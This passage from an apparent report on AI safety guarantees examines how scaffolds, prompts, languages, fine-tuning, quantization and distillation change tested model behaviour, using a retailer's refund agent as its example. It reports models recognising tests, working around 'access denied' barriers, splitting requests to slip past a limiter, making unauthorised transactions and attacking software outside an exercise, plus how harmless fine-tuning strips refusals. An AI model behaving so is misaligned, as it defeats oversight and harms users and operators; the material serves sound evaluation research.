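The table gives some support to a sceptic's view that a provider that includes only checkable conditions might write a precise contract about minor matters. The provider can easily count the words in a prompt, but the retailer probably loses far more to customers who lie, and nobody can check for that in advance.

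The pattern has exceptions. Keeping customers' text out of the system prompt matters a great deal, and the retailer can test for it in an afternoon. Other conditions can be checked later. The retailer cannot know whether a given customer is honest, but it can investigate a random sample of 300 paid refunds. If it finds no fraud, it can conclude from the rule of three, with 95% confidence, that less than 1% of paid refunds are fraudulent, provided that its investigators would have recognised any fraud in the sample.

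The provider can also measure how much an uncheckable condition matters by having testers break it. Suppose the model requests an improper refund in 0.1% of conversations with honest testers and 3% with testers who lie. If 1% of the retailer's customers lie, the overall rate is about 0.13%, and if 5% lie, it is about 0.25%. The retailer doesn't know how many of its customers lie, but it can plan for the higher rate. These estimates are reliable only to the extent that the testers lie as skilfully as real fraudsters.

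Bensalem and colleagues propose a more general remedy, which they call robust contracts. If the assumption fails by no more than some tolerance ε, the guarantee weakens at most in proportion instead of lapsing. This requires a way to measure how far a situation is from satisfying the assumption. Engineers can do that for a speed or a distance, but Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that no suitable measure exists yet for the meaning of language. For example, adding one sentence to a system prompt may change nothing, or it may raise the refund limit to $500. They expect deployments would still need monitoring for larger departures from the tested conditions.

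No real shop could meet an assumption that all its customers are honest. The provider would do better to leave that assumption out of the contract and publish the model's failure rate with dishonest testers.

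## What do safety evaluations assume without saying so?

Even a failure rate for dishonest customers, such as the 3% in the earlier example, comes from one particular test. Suppose each tester wrote two or three short messages in English. Suppose also that the provider used its own system prompt and scaffold, turned off its filters, and had another model read the transcripts and count the improper requests. In contract terms, the 3% is a guarantee and these conditions are its assumption. But the provider may publish the 3% with only some of the conditions, and the retailer's agent talks to customers in four languages, through different software, with the filters on.

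Some of these differences won't matter, but to find out which ones, someone has to change a condition and rerun the test.

### Changing the scaffold and the question format

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models from six companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, on four sets of questions. These covered social bias, common misconceptions, the refusal of harmful and harmless requests, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. Gringras pre-registered the study by publicly filing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, and logged later departures from the plan. The main results are based on 60,112 scored answers.

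Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds:

- **ReAct.** The model alternates between reasoning and calling simple tools, such as a calculator.
- **Critic.** A second call to the same model reviews the answer, and the model may then revise it once.
- **Map-reduce.** The model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each one in a separate call, and combines the results in a final call.

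Direct answers were safe 75.9% of the time. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for "no practical difference". Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

These averages conceal large differences between models. The table gives the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion on the sycophancy questions. (Gringras had to discard the data for the sixth model.)

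| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

An integrator that saw only the last row would conclude that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy. If it then built on Opus, its product would resist users' opinions roughly a third less often than Opus did in the direct test. This matters to the retailer because a sycophantic agent may give in to a customer who insists on a refund.

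In a smaller experiment, Gringras asked five of the models 220 questions twice, once with a list of answers to choose from and once without. The models resisted the user's opinion in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open-ended ones. Open-ended answers also scored about five points higher on bias and six on misconceptions, but multiple-choice answers scored nine points higher on a test of general knowledge. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 did best in multiple choice and Opus did best in open-ended answers. Most of the well-known safety benchmarks are multiple-choice, but the refund agent never gets a list of answers to choose from.

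### How a scaffold loses part of the question

Map-reduce often removes the answer options from a question before the model answers it. The bias questions describe a situation involving two people and ask something about one of them. Often the correct answer is that the passage does not say, which is one of the listed options. Gringras recorded the contents of each call and found the options in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that answered the sub-questions. The other calls therefore answered an open question, which was unintended. The final call received the original question and its options again, but its input also included the earlier answers.

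Gringras tested this explanation by adding the options to every call, on 200 questions about bias and misconceptions. Opus then recovered 91% of what it had lost, DeepSeek 66%, Mistral 63% and GPT-5.2 40%. Llama 4 recovered nothing, so the missing options can't explain all of the losses. Longer reasoning does not seem to be the cause. When Gringras asked models to reason at length without splitting the question, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by between 5.5 and 30 points on the same questions.

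The retailer could make the same mistake without any multiple-choice questions. Suppose its scaffold uses one model call to summarise the complaint and another to decide on the refund. If the summary leaves out that the customer has already received a refund for this order, the second call may grant another. A provider that tested the model on whole conversations would not have seen this failure.

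The study has limits, most of which Gringras points out. A program scored the multiple-choice answers against a key, while a language model judged the open ones, so the gap of 5 to 20 points reflects a change of scoring as well as format. Gringras also compared the judge with a keyword search for refusals, and found that the search would have created, reversed or overstated four out of five exploratory findings. One apparent fall of 14.2 points for DeepSeek was a rise of 3.6 under the judge. The scaffolds lacked the retrieval, memory and tuned prompts of a commercial product. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without Opus, the loss from map-reduce shrinks to 5.6 points but remains clear.

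Gringras did not test dangerous capabilities or deception, so these effects may differ in size there. But the study shows that an integrator cannot assume a scaffold is harmless because it was harmless on average or for another model.

### Longer conversations, other languages, different instructions

Many safety tests consist of a single message and a single reply. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed conversations in which the user keeps pursuing a harmful goal, and found that a model that is safe in its first reply may not stay safe. It attributes the decline to sustained pressure rather than to length alone. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a set of Japanese medical conversations, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Model rankings can also change. On the tests for Chinese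 teenagers in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), the model that ranked third on single messages ranked eighth on conversations, and the one that ranked sixth rose to first.

The failure rate in long conversations also depends on whether an evaluation counts messages or conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) scores simulated conversations about mental health by the share of the model's *messages* that comply with policy. Suppose that 1% of a model's messages break a rule and that every conversation has 20 messages from the model. The share of conversations with a failure could then be anywhere from 1%, if every model message in the affected conversations breaks the rule, to 20%, if no two failures fall in the same conversation. An integrator that has to compensate each affected customer needs the rate per conversation.

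The evidence on whether safety varies by language is mixed. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) covers 23 languages and finds that models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages with little training text, while still answering harmless ones. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) measures the gap between English and Somali in models that anyone can download. But *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated a well-known earlier test with 13 models from 2025 and 2026 in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and found that the gap had largely closed. It was within one percentage point for the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

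A retailer that uses one of those models can probably worry less that the language of a harmful request will affect whether the model refuses it. But these studies did not measure whether a model applies a refund policy correctly to a complaint written in Swahili. Scoring is also harder across languages. The models in *ROK-FORTRESS* wrote Korean replies half as long as their English ones, and a scoring guide may favour longer replies.

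Instructions can change results even more. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and many opportunities for mistakes, with and without a policy telling the model when to ask the user for approval. With the policy, the share of relevant tests in which the model made unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gives its users this policy by default, so a retailer that writes its own system prompt would have to check that the prompt includes it before relying on the lower rates.

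Extra caution in the instructions can also do harm. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only how insistently the prompts told the model to look for bias. The most insistent version lowered all six models' accuracy on the bias questions by 2 to 22 points, partly because the models more often replied that the answer could not be determined when the passage gave it. A similar instruction about misconceptions raised all six models' scores on the misconception questions. A retailer that tells its agent to watch for fraud might similarly see fewer wrong refunds but more refusals of honest customers.

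### When the model recognises the test

Safety evaluations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two apart evaluation awareness. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of it inside its Claude models in about 26% of the problems in a popular programming benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. In 50.6% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Astra seldom misbehaved, but Apollo did not regard this as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra showed this awareness and Apollo had only three days for testing.

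A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and findings on this conflict. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that training a model against scheming reduced its covert actions but also made it more aware of its situation. *The Evaluation Differential* notes that this awareness may explain part of the improvement. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic suppressed such awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by altering the model's internal activity, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of several openly available models.

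A provider can estimate how much difference recognition could make. Let r be the share of test conversations in which the model recognises the test, and suppose that it never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves at rate f in the rest, the test will show

measured rate = f × (1 − r), so f = measured rate / (1 − r).

Suppose the measured rate of improper refund requests is 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises half the tests, the true rate is 2 in 10,000, which the retailer could easily accept. If it recognises 99% of them, the true rate is 1 in 100. The result therefore depends heavily on r, the share of tests the model recognises. Providers usually estimate r by searching the model's written reasoning, which misses any recognition the model does not write down. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) suggests that the ability to recognise tests is widespread, since leading models that read a transcript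 can tell tests from real use well above chance, but it does not show that they notice while answering. The formula also assumes that the model spots tests at random. If tempting scenarios look the most staged, the model will recognise the tests that would have caught it, and the true rate f will be higher than the formula gives.

Replaying real work is one way to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks of its own employees and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last step, while another model simulated the tools' responses. Astra's written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the cases, far less than in Apollo's scenarios but more than the 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra received 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than Sol, and 57% fewer when OpenAI left out the cases where either model mentioned a test. The retailer could replay its own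 past refund conversations in the same way, so that the test would include its own customers, languages and system prompt.

### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Testers often deliberately make a test harsher than real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with the cyber classifiers switched off. These filters block requests for help with hacking, and the public service has them on. The model worked on hard hacking exercises in a simulated network where internet access seemed to be available by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed an attack on software outside the exercise by inserting malicious code into it, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

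OpenAI's system card gives a different rate for AISI's tests of Astra, 60 out of 499 runs (12%). The rate fell to 2 out of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. An integrator could not use either 12% or 29.2% without knowing the configuration behind it.

A harsher test can still support a guarantee. Suppose the provider tests the refund model without the retailer's limiter and finds that it requests more than $100 in 0.1% of conversations. The limiter only rejects requests, so it seems that the retailer will pay out more than $100 on an order in at most 0.1% of conversations. In the notation of sets, if H is the set of conversations that end badly without the safeguard and H′ the set that end badly with it, then

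H′ ⊆ H,

and the rate with the safeguard cannot be higher than the rate without it.

This holds only if the model does nothing new when the safeguard stops it. A model that receives the message "refund rejected, limit $100" might split the same sum into smaller requests, which get past a limiter that keeps no record of earlier ones. The test without the limiter would not reveal this, because it never produced a rejection. Models do sometimes react this way. When OpenAI started simulated office tasks just after the model had hit a barrier such as an "access denied" error, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The retailer can restore the bound by having its scaffold end the conversation at the first rejection and pass it to a member of staff. Any overpayment must then have happened before a rejection, so it would also have happened in the provider's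 test.

The rest of the configuration also has to be no worse than in the test, and a single test can be harsher than deployment in some respects and milder in others. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network designed to be very hard to break into. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The attack was made easier because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows's protections, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than intended. But the models had no human help, and the network lacked the old and neglected systems that real networks often contain.

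So the successes do not show how often the public version would break into a real company, and Sol's failure does not prove that it lacks the ability. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI describes its results as a minimum, and AISI has found in other work that models achieve more when they can use more computing power. A test supports the claim that a model cannot do something only if the model had at least as much help in the test as any user could give it.

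For most conditions, nobody knows which setting is the harsher test. Map-reduce was harsher than direct questions for Opus on sycophancy but milder for Llama 4. Recognizing a test can also make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had concluded that no one could get hurt, the test overstates the danger, though AISI thinks the model might behave the same way outside a simulation.

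### What an evaluation report should record

*The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that produces a restricted claim instead of a score. For the refund model, the claim might be that it requested an improper refund in 3% of English conversations with up to three customer messages, under a given system prompt and with the filters off. The retailer would need the following information to judge whether a result like this covers its own agent.

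| Condition | What the report should record | What the retailer compares |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | The version that answered, reasoning setting and output limit | The version and settings it pays for |
| Question format | Chosen from a list, written freely, or carried out as an action | Its agent writes replies and requests refunds |
| Conversation | Number of turns, and whether the rate is per message or per conversation | Its own transcripts |
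| Context length | Shortest and longest inputs | The length of its prompt plus order data |
| Language | Number of tests and failure rate in each | Its customers' languages |
| System prompt | The full text, with any standard policies | Its own prompt |
| Scaffold | What each call to the model contained | What its own calls contain |
| Tools | Which tools, whether real or simulated, and what they returned after an error | Its order database and limiter |
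| Safeguards | Which ones were on | Which ones apply to its account |
| Scoring | Who or what judged the answers, and how often a check by people agreed | What it would itself count as an improper refund |
| Test recognition | How often the model recognised the test, and how the testers measured this | Little, unless it replays its own traffic |

The report has to describe what ran, which may differ from the plan. Gringras threw out 2,000 answers because an older Gemini model had produced them, and a configuration error had capped the scaffolds' answers at half the length he had registered. OpenAI set up a health benchmark incorrectly and corrected Astra's scores 19 days after publishing them.

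Even a complete record will seldom match the retailer's deployment on every row. Eleven conditions with only three possible values each give 177,147 configurations, and no provider can test them all. Testing the conditions one at a time would be enough if their effects added up, but in Gringras's study a scaffold's effect depended on the model and the set of questions. The retailer therefore has to repeat the test on its own configuration, which requires the test conversations and the scoring instructions. If the provider publishes them, later models may learn them in training and recognise them. The provider could instead give each integrator a few hundred conversations in confidence and keep the rest for itself.

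## Do guarantees survive fine-tuning, quantization and distillation?

A retailer that has tested the provider's model in its own configuration may still want to change the model. It might train it further on 5,000 past conversations so that the agent adopts the shop's tone, or compress it to run on cheaper computers. Any such change alters the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that determine its replies. Integrators commonly use three operations:

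- **Fine-tuning** continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of examples.
- **Quantization** stores each weight less precisely, so that the model needs less memory.
- **Distillation** trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher.

The provider's evidence supports the claim M ∩ A ⊆ G for the original model M. The modified model M′ can produce different runs, which that evidence doesn't cover. To carry the guarantee over, someone has to either test M′ or show that the modification changes the failure rate by no more than a known amount. The retailer's limiter still works, because it is separate code. But if the retailer downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, the retailer loses the filters on the provider's servers.

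### A bound on the change

A bound would ideally follow from the size of the modification. Let R(θ) be the failure rate of a model with weights θ, and let u be the change in the weights. If the rate can rise or fall by at most L for each unit of change, then

|R(θ + u) − R(θ)| ≤ L × ‖u‖,

where ‖u‖ is the size of u. A provider that knew L could tell integrators how far they may alter the weights before the failure rate exceeds some limit.

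Nobody seems to know L for a real model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) derives a bound of this kind but does not estimate L, and warns that it can be large. The inequality may not hold when a model always picks its most likely next token, because a tiny change in the weights can then make it pick a different one. So for now an integrator has to rely on tests.

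### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Most of these tests measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests, as its provider trained it to. In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could undo this training, and that even harmless examples could weaken it.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect from fine-tuning on harmless data. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models on examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They trained all the weights in one version and used LoRA in another. LoRA needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply.

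| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Extra safety training before fine-tuning did not prevent the damage. Two versions of Llama that had received it gave no unsafe replies at first, but after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, 59.6% and 85.7% of their replies were unsafe.

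The tuned models still seemed to recognise harmful requests. When Guo and colleagues copied the original model's final-layer activations into the tuned model, they restored 97% of its preference for refusing. They conclude that fine-tuning had disturbed the last step, which turns recognition into a refusal. This would explain why a small amount of data did so much damage.

The settings were harsh, however. Training all the weights on 5,000 examples also cut Llama's score on a general-knowledge test from 69% to 28%, and a retailer would be unlikely to release such a model. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, measured both how well each model learned its task and how safe it was. They used LoRA to fine-tune four models on five harmless data sets, including school mathematics and science questions, and then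 asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the data and recovered later. By the end, when the models usually did best on their task, the two largest were about as safe as before and a third was safer. Only the smallest, with about a billion weights, was less safe on average.

Ordinary data also did little damage in *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). After fine-tuning on 1,000 Alpaca examples, three models scored between 1.0 and 1.7 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, close to their behaviour before. But Wang and colleagues also built a data set in which a content filter flagged nothing, and fine-tuning on it raised the scores to between 1.9 and 2.8. A fine-tuning service that only screens uploads for harmful content could let such data through.

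Other studies report moderate average effects. In *SafeGene* (2026), the attack success rate rose from 32% to 40% after fine-tuning across five model families, and in *NeST* (2026), it rose from 45% to 54% across ten fine-tuned models. Averages can hide opposite effects, though. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), one family of medical models was safer than the models it came from, and three others were less safe.

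Some findings conflict. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics made Llama-3.1-8B substantially less safe, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues found no lasting change in safety with the same model, method and data. Small differences in procedure may explain this. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that seemingly unimportant changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety scores.

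The scoring can also mislead. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned models on multiple-choice questions, and some of these models then answered harmful questions with a single letter. An automatic safety classifier labelled many of these replies unsafe. The models had lost the ability to answer properly, which needs a different repair from a loss of safety.

On this evidence, the mildest option is LoRA with a small amount of ordinary data. But none of these studies measured whether a tuned model follows a company's rules on refunds. Training on the shop's past conversations could well improve how well it follows those rules, or could teach it the mistakes staff made in them.

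### Bad examples with wide effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of questions outside the training subject.

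Researchers usually choose the training data to produce this effect, so these rates don't apply to ordinary fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models, and it was stronger in larger models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends stopping training early, because models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw more unsafe replies early in training than at the end. The two studies measured different behaviour with different data. An integrator can't assume either pattern applies to its own model, so it has to test the version it intends to release.

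A single score for that version may not be enough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and 13 data sets and tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways. A retailer would care much more about a model that deceives customers than about one with odd political opinions.

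### Rounding the weights

A model that stores each weight in 16 bits can usually run at 8 bits with little loss of quality. At 4 bits, each weight can take only sixteen values, and the model needs about a quarter of the memory. An integrator can make a quantized copy with a single command or download one that a stranger made.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared copies of six small models in several formats. The table gives the largest change in how often any model refused harmful requests. The first six formats belong to GGUF, a family of file formats that people often use to run models on their own computers. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to choose the rounded values.

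| Format | Bits per weight, roughly | Models | Largest change in refusal rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 to 5 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 |

In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, measured answer quality stayed about the same or improved while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points on a direct test. One GPTQ copy of a Llama model scored 8 points higher on quality and refused 68 points less. An integrator that checked only answer quality would have missed the drop in refusals, a silent violation.

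Another study found smaller effects, in both directions. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared copies of three small models with their originals, request by request. The 8-bit copies gave a different verdict (compliance instead of refusal, or the reverse) on 3% to 10% of requests, but the changes roughly cancelled out and no overall rate shifted significantly. At 4 bits the results varied:

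- Qwen2.5-3B complied with more harmful requests in a test designed to get past its initial refusal, 24.2% instead of 18.0%. When Kaya judged a sample of the replies by hand, the estimated rise was 19 points, with a wide margin of error.
- Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer disguised harmful requests, 34.8% instead of 45.0%. It had not become better at recognising harm, since it also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style.
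- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

Kaya then tested whether the size of the rounding error explained the shifts, as a bound based on ‖u‖ would imply. Random errors of the same size barely changed the models' behaviour on average. The actual rounding errors, scaled to half their size, made Llama comply 5.8 points less often, although a standard measure of its quality hardly changed. The pattern of the errors therefore matters, and it differs between quantized files. This may be why Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused 23 points less often while Kaya's AWQ copy of the same model showed no significant change, though the two studies also used different requests.

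The results favour 8-bit copies, but they don't support a rule that every 4-bit copy is unsafe, because copies in the popular Q4_K_M format changed little in both studies. All of these models are small. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), which reviews earlier work, reports that larger models behave more consistently across quantization methods and that quantization during training tends to harm safety more than rounding afterwards. A contract should name the exact file, because 4-bit copies can behave very differently from one another.

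### What a student inherits

Distillation starts with one model, the student, and trains it on data written by another, the teacher. Neither model's guarantee covers the resulting model, and developers may not check which properties it has lost. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) observes that evaluations of students focus on the teacher's skills and leave out its safety traits.

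After distillation, student models can comply with harmful requests they previously refused. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), students from several model families became better at harmless tasks but complied with more harmful requests. Distillation can also worsen some behaviors and improve others in the same model. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared a model distilled from a reasoning teacher with an ordinary chat model. The distilled model agreed with stereotypes more often (10.5% against 4.9%) and refused more harmless moral questions (32% against 0.5%), but it leaked private information less often.

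A teacher model can pass on attitudes to a student through correct answers to ordinary questions. In *Imprinting* (2026), student models were trained on answers from teachers that either accepted or avoided risks of harm to people. Each student then made choices like its teacher's, although the training questions tested only reasoning and knowledge.

Distillation passes on hidden behaviour less predictably. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that refused requests whenever a secret trigger appeared. Students trained only on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while those trained on the teachers' probabilities for each possible next word inherited substantially more. An integrator who doesn't know the trigger would probably never see the behaviour in a test.

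Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that unwanted traits can pass from a teacher model to a student model through data that seem unrelated to those traits. In their main experiments, a teacher with some trait, such as a liking for owls, generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed sequences in the wrong format and trained a student on the rest, and the student acquired the same trait. They called this subliminal learning, and did not observe it when teacher and student started from different base models.

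Later work has qualified the finding. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a liking for an animal could pass through paraphrases of unrelated text, but the effect was strong for only two of five traits, and the experiments did not cover traits relevant to safety. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on the LoRA settings and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning may therefore involve a trade-off, since LoRA protected refusals better in Guo and colleagues' experiments. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that traits faded or stayed at the same level over several generations of students.

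A retailer that distils a small refund model is probably at greater risk from visible errors in the teacher's answers than from subliminal learning. But the research weakens one assumption a contract might include, that removing all unsafe content from the student's training data makes the student safe.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Some researchers try to build refusals that persist through later training. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open models, five of which had such safeguards, against nine kinds of modification. For each model and modification, they searched for the settings that did the most damage while lowering the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Every model reached at least 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. One safeguard, TAR, lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model's knowledge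 score fell from about 45% to 18% before any modification. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similarly negative verdict on TAR.

Those figures apply to someone trying to remove the safeguards. The results with harmless data are more relevant to an honest integrator. One safeguard lowered Llama-3-8B's average harmfulness after harmless tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. A provider could use this to reduce accidental damage, but it still could not promise a limit on that damage.

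O'Brien and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2025. They filtered text about biological threats out of their models' training data and reported that the models resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material. This works because fine-tuning, which can quickly remove a refusal, cannot uncover knowledge that a model never had. Hossain and colleagues mention this approach but tested only refusal-based safeguards. Filtering could support a guarantee that a capability is missing, although users could still put the missing material into a prompt. It would not help with refunds, because a refund agent needs to know how refunds work.

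An integrator can also repair the model afterwards. After training on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only ten examples of refusals to bring unsafe replies back to 0%. After training on 5,000, they needed 50. In *NeST*, a repair step reduced the success rate of attacks on the ten fine-tuned models from 54% to under 1%. But a repair changes the weights again, so the integrator has to test the repaired model too.

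### How large the new test must be

Comparing the modified model with the original can detect a substantial change using a few hundred requests. Suppose the retailer sends the same 500 harmful requests to both models, and the verdict changes on 50 of them. If the modification has no overall effect, about 25 should change in each direction. A difference of 16 or more between the two directions, about three percentage points, would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that a model can get worse on some groups of requests while its average stays the same, so the retailer should also compare results by group, for instance by language.

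This comparison cannot renew a guarantee about rare failures. For the refund contract,

P(M′ fails) ≤ P(M fails) + P(M′ fails where M does not).

The old test bounds the first term, but the last term is unknown until someone tests M′. To recover the original bound, the retailer would need to test M′ on 30,000 conversations without a failure, as many as the provider needed for M.

The provider could save its customers some of this work by testing a few common variants, such as an 8-bit copy, and publishing a weak contract for each. An integrator that downloads a variant could compare the file's hash with the published hash to confirm that it has the tested weights. An integrator that modifies the model itself would have to test the result, and may also take on legal duties for the modified model.

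The table gives the smallest re-test for a retailer that can tolerate a shift of about three points in its refusal rate. The bound on refunds requires the 30,000 conversations in every case.

| Operation | What may change | Evidence | Smallest re-test, besides refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | Refusals, general ability, behaviour on unrelated subjects | Unsafe replies rose from 6% to 75% after 100 harmless examples (Guo and colleagues) | 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests to both models, a knowledge test, and open questions on unrelated subjects, with people reading a sample |
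| Fine-tuning with LoRA | The same, usually less | Little lasting change in two 8B models (Vishnubhotla and colleagues), but 45% unsafe replies after 5,000 examples (Guo and colleagues) | The same, on the version for release |
| Quantization to 8 bits | Single replies, seldom the overall rate | No significant shift (Kaya), at most 2.6 points (Kadadekar) | 500 harmful requests to both models, using the exact file |
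| Quantization to 4 bits or fewer | Refusals, in either direction | From almost no change to a fall of 68 points (Kadadekar) | 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests to both models, using the exact file |
| Distillation | Any behaviour of the starting model, plus traits of the teacher | Students adopted their teachers' attitude to harm (*Imprinting*) | The complete evaluation that a new model would need |

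## What happens to a contract when users are hostile?

The 30,000 clean conversations that support the refund guarantee are evidence only about customers who write like the testers. Some customers will instead try one wording after another until the agent pays.

Embedded-systems contracts rarely have to deal with people looking for inputs that cause failures. Sensors drift, dirt covers a camera and heat wears out a chip, but nobody causes these problems in order to make the brakes fail. Ariane 5's trajectory triggered a software fault, but nobody had chosen it for that purpose. Car engineers handle deliberate attacks under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

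### Why an average no longer helps

Suppose the provider has shown that the model requests an improper refund in one conversation in a million. A retailer with a million conversations a year would expect to lose about $100. Let P(x) be the share of conversations in which a customer sends the message x, and f(x) the probability that the model fails on it. The provider has measured

average failure rate = Σ P(x) × f(x).

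An attacker can ignore P(x) and search for the message with the highest f(x), and the average hardly limits how high that value can be. For example, a message that always works for the attacker, but that only one ordinary customer in a million would send, would barely change the measured rate.

Whoever finds this message can use it again. If the attacker posts it on a forum and readers use it to obtain 2,000 refunds of $100, the retailer loses $200,000, and the year's failure rate is about 2,000 times the promised rate. The provider can reply that it assumed ordinary customers when it promised that rate. Nothing signaled that this assumption had failed, because every message came from a logged-in customer with a real order.

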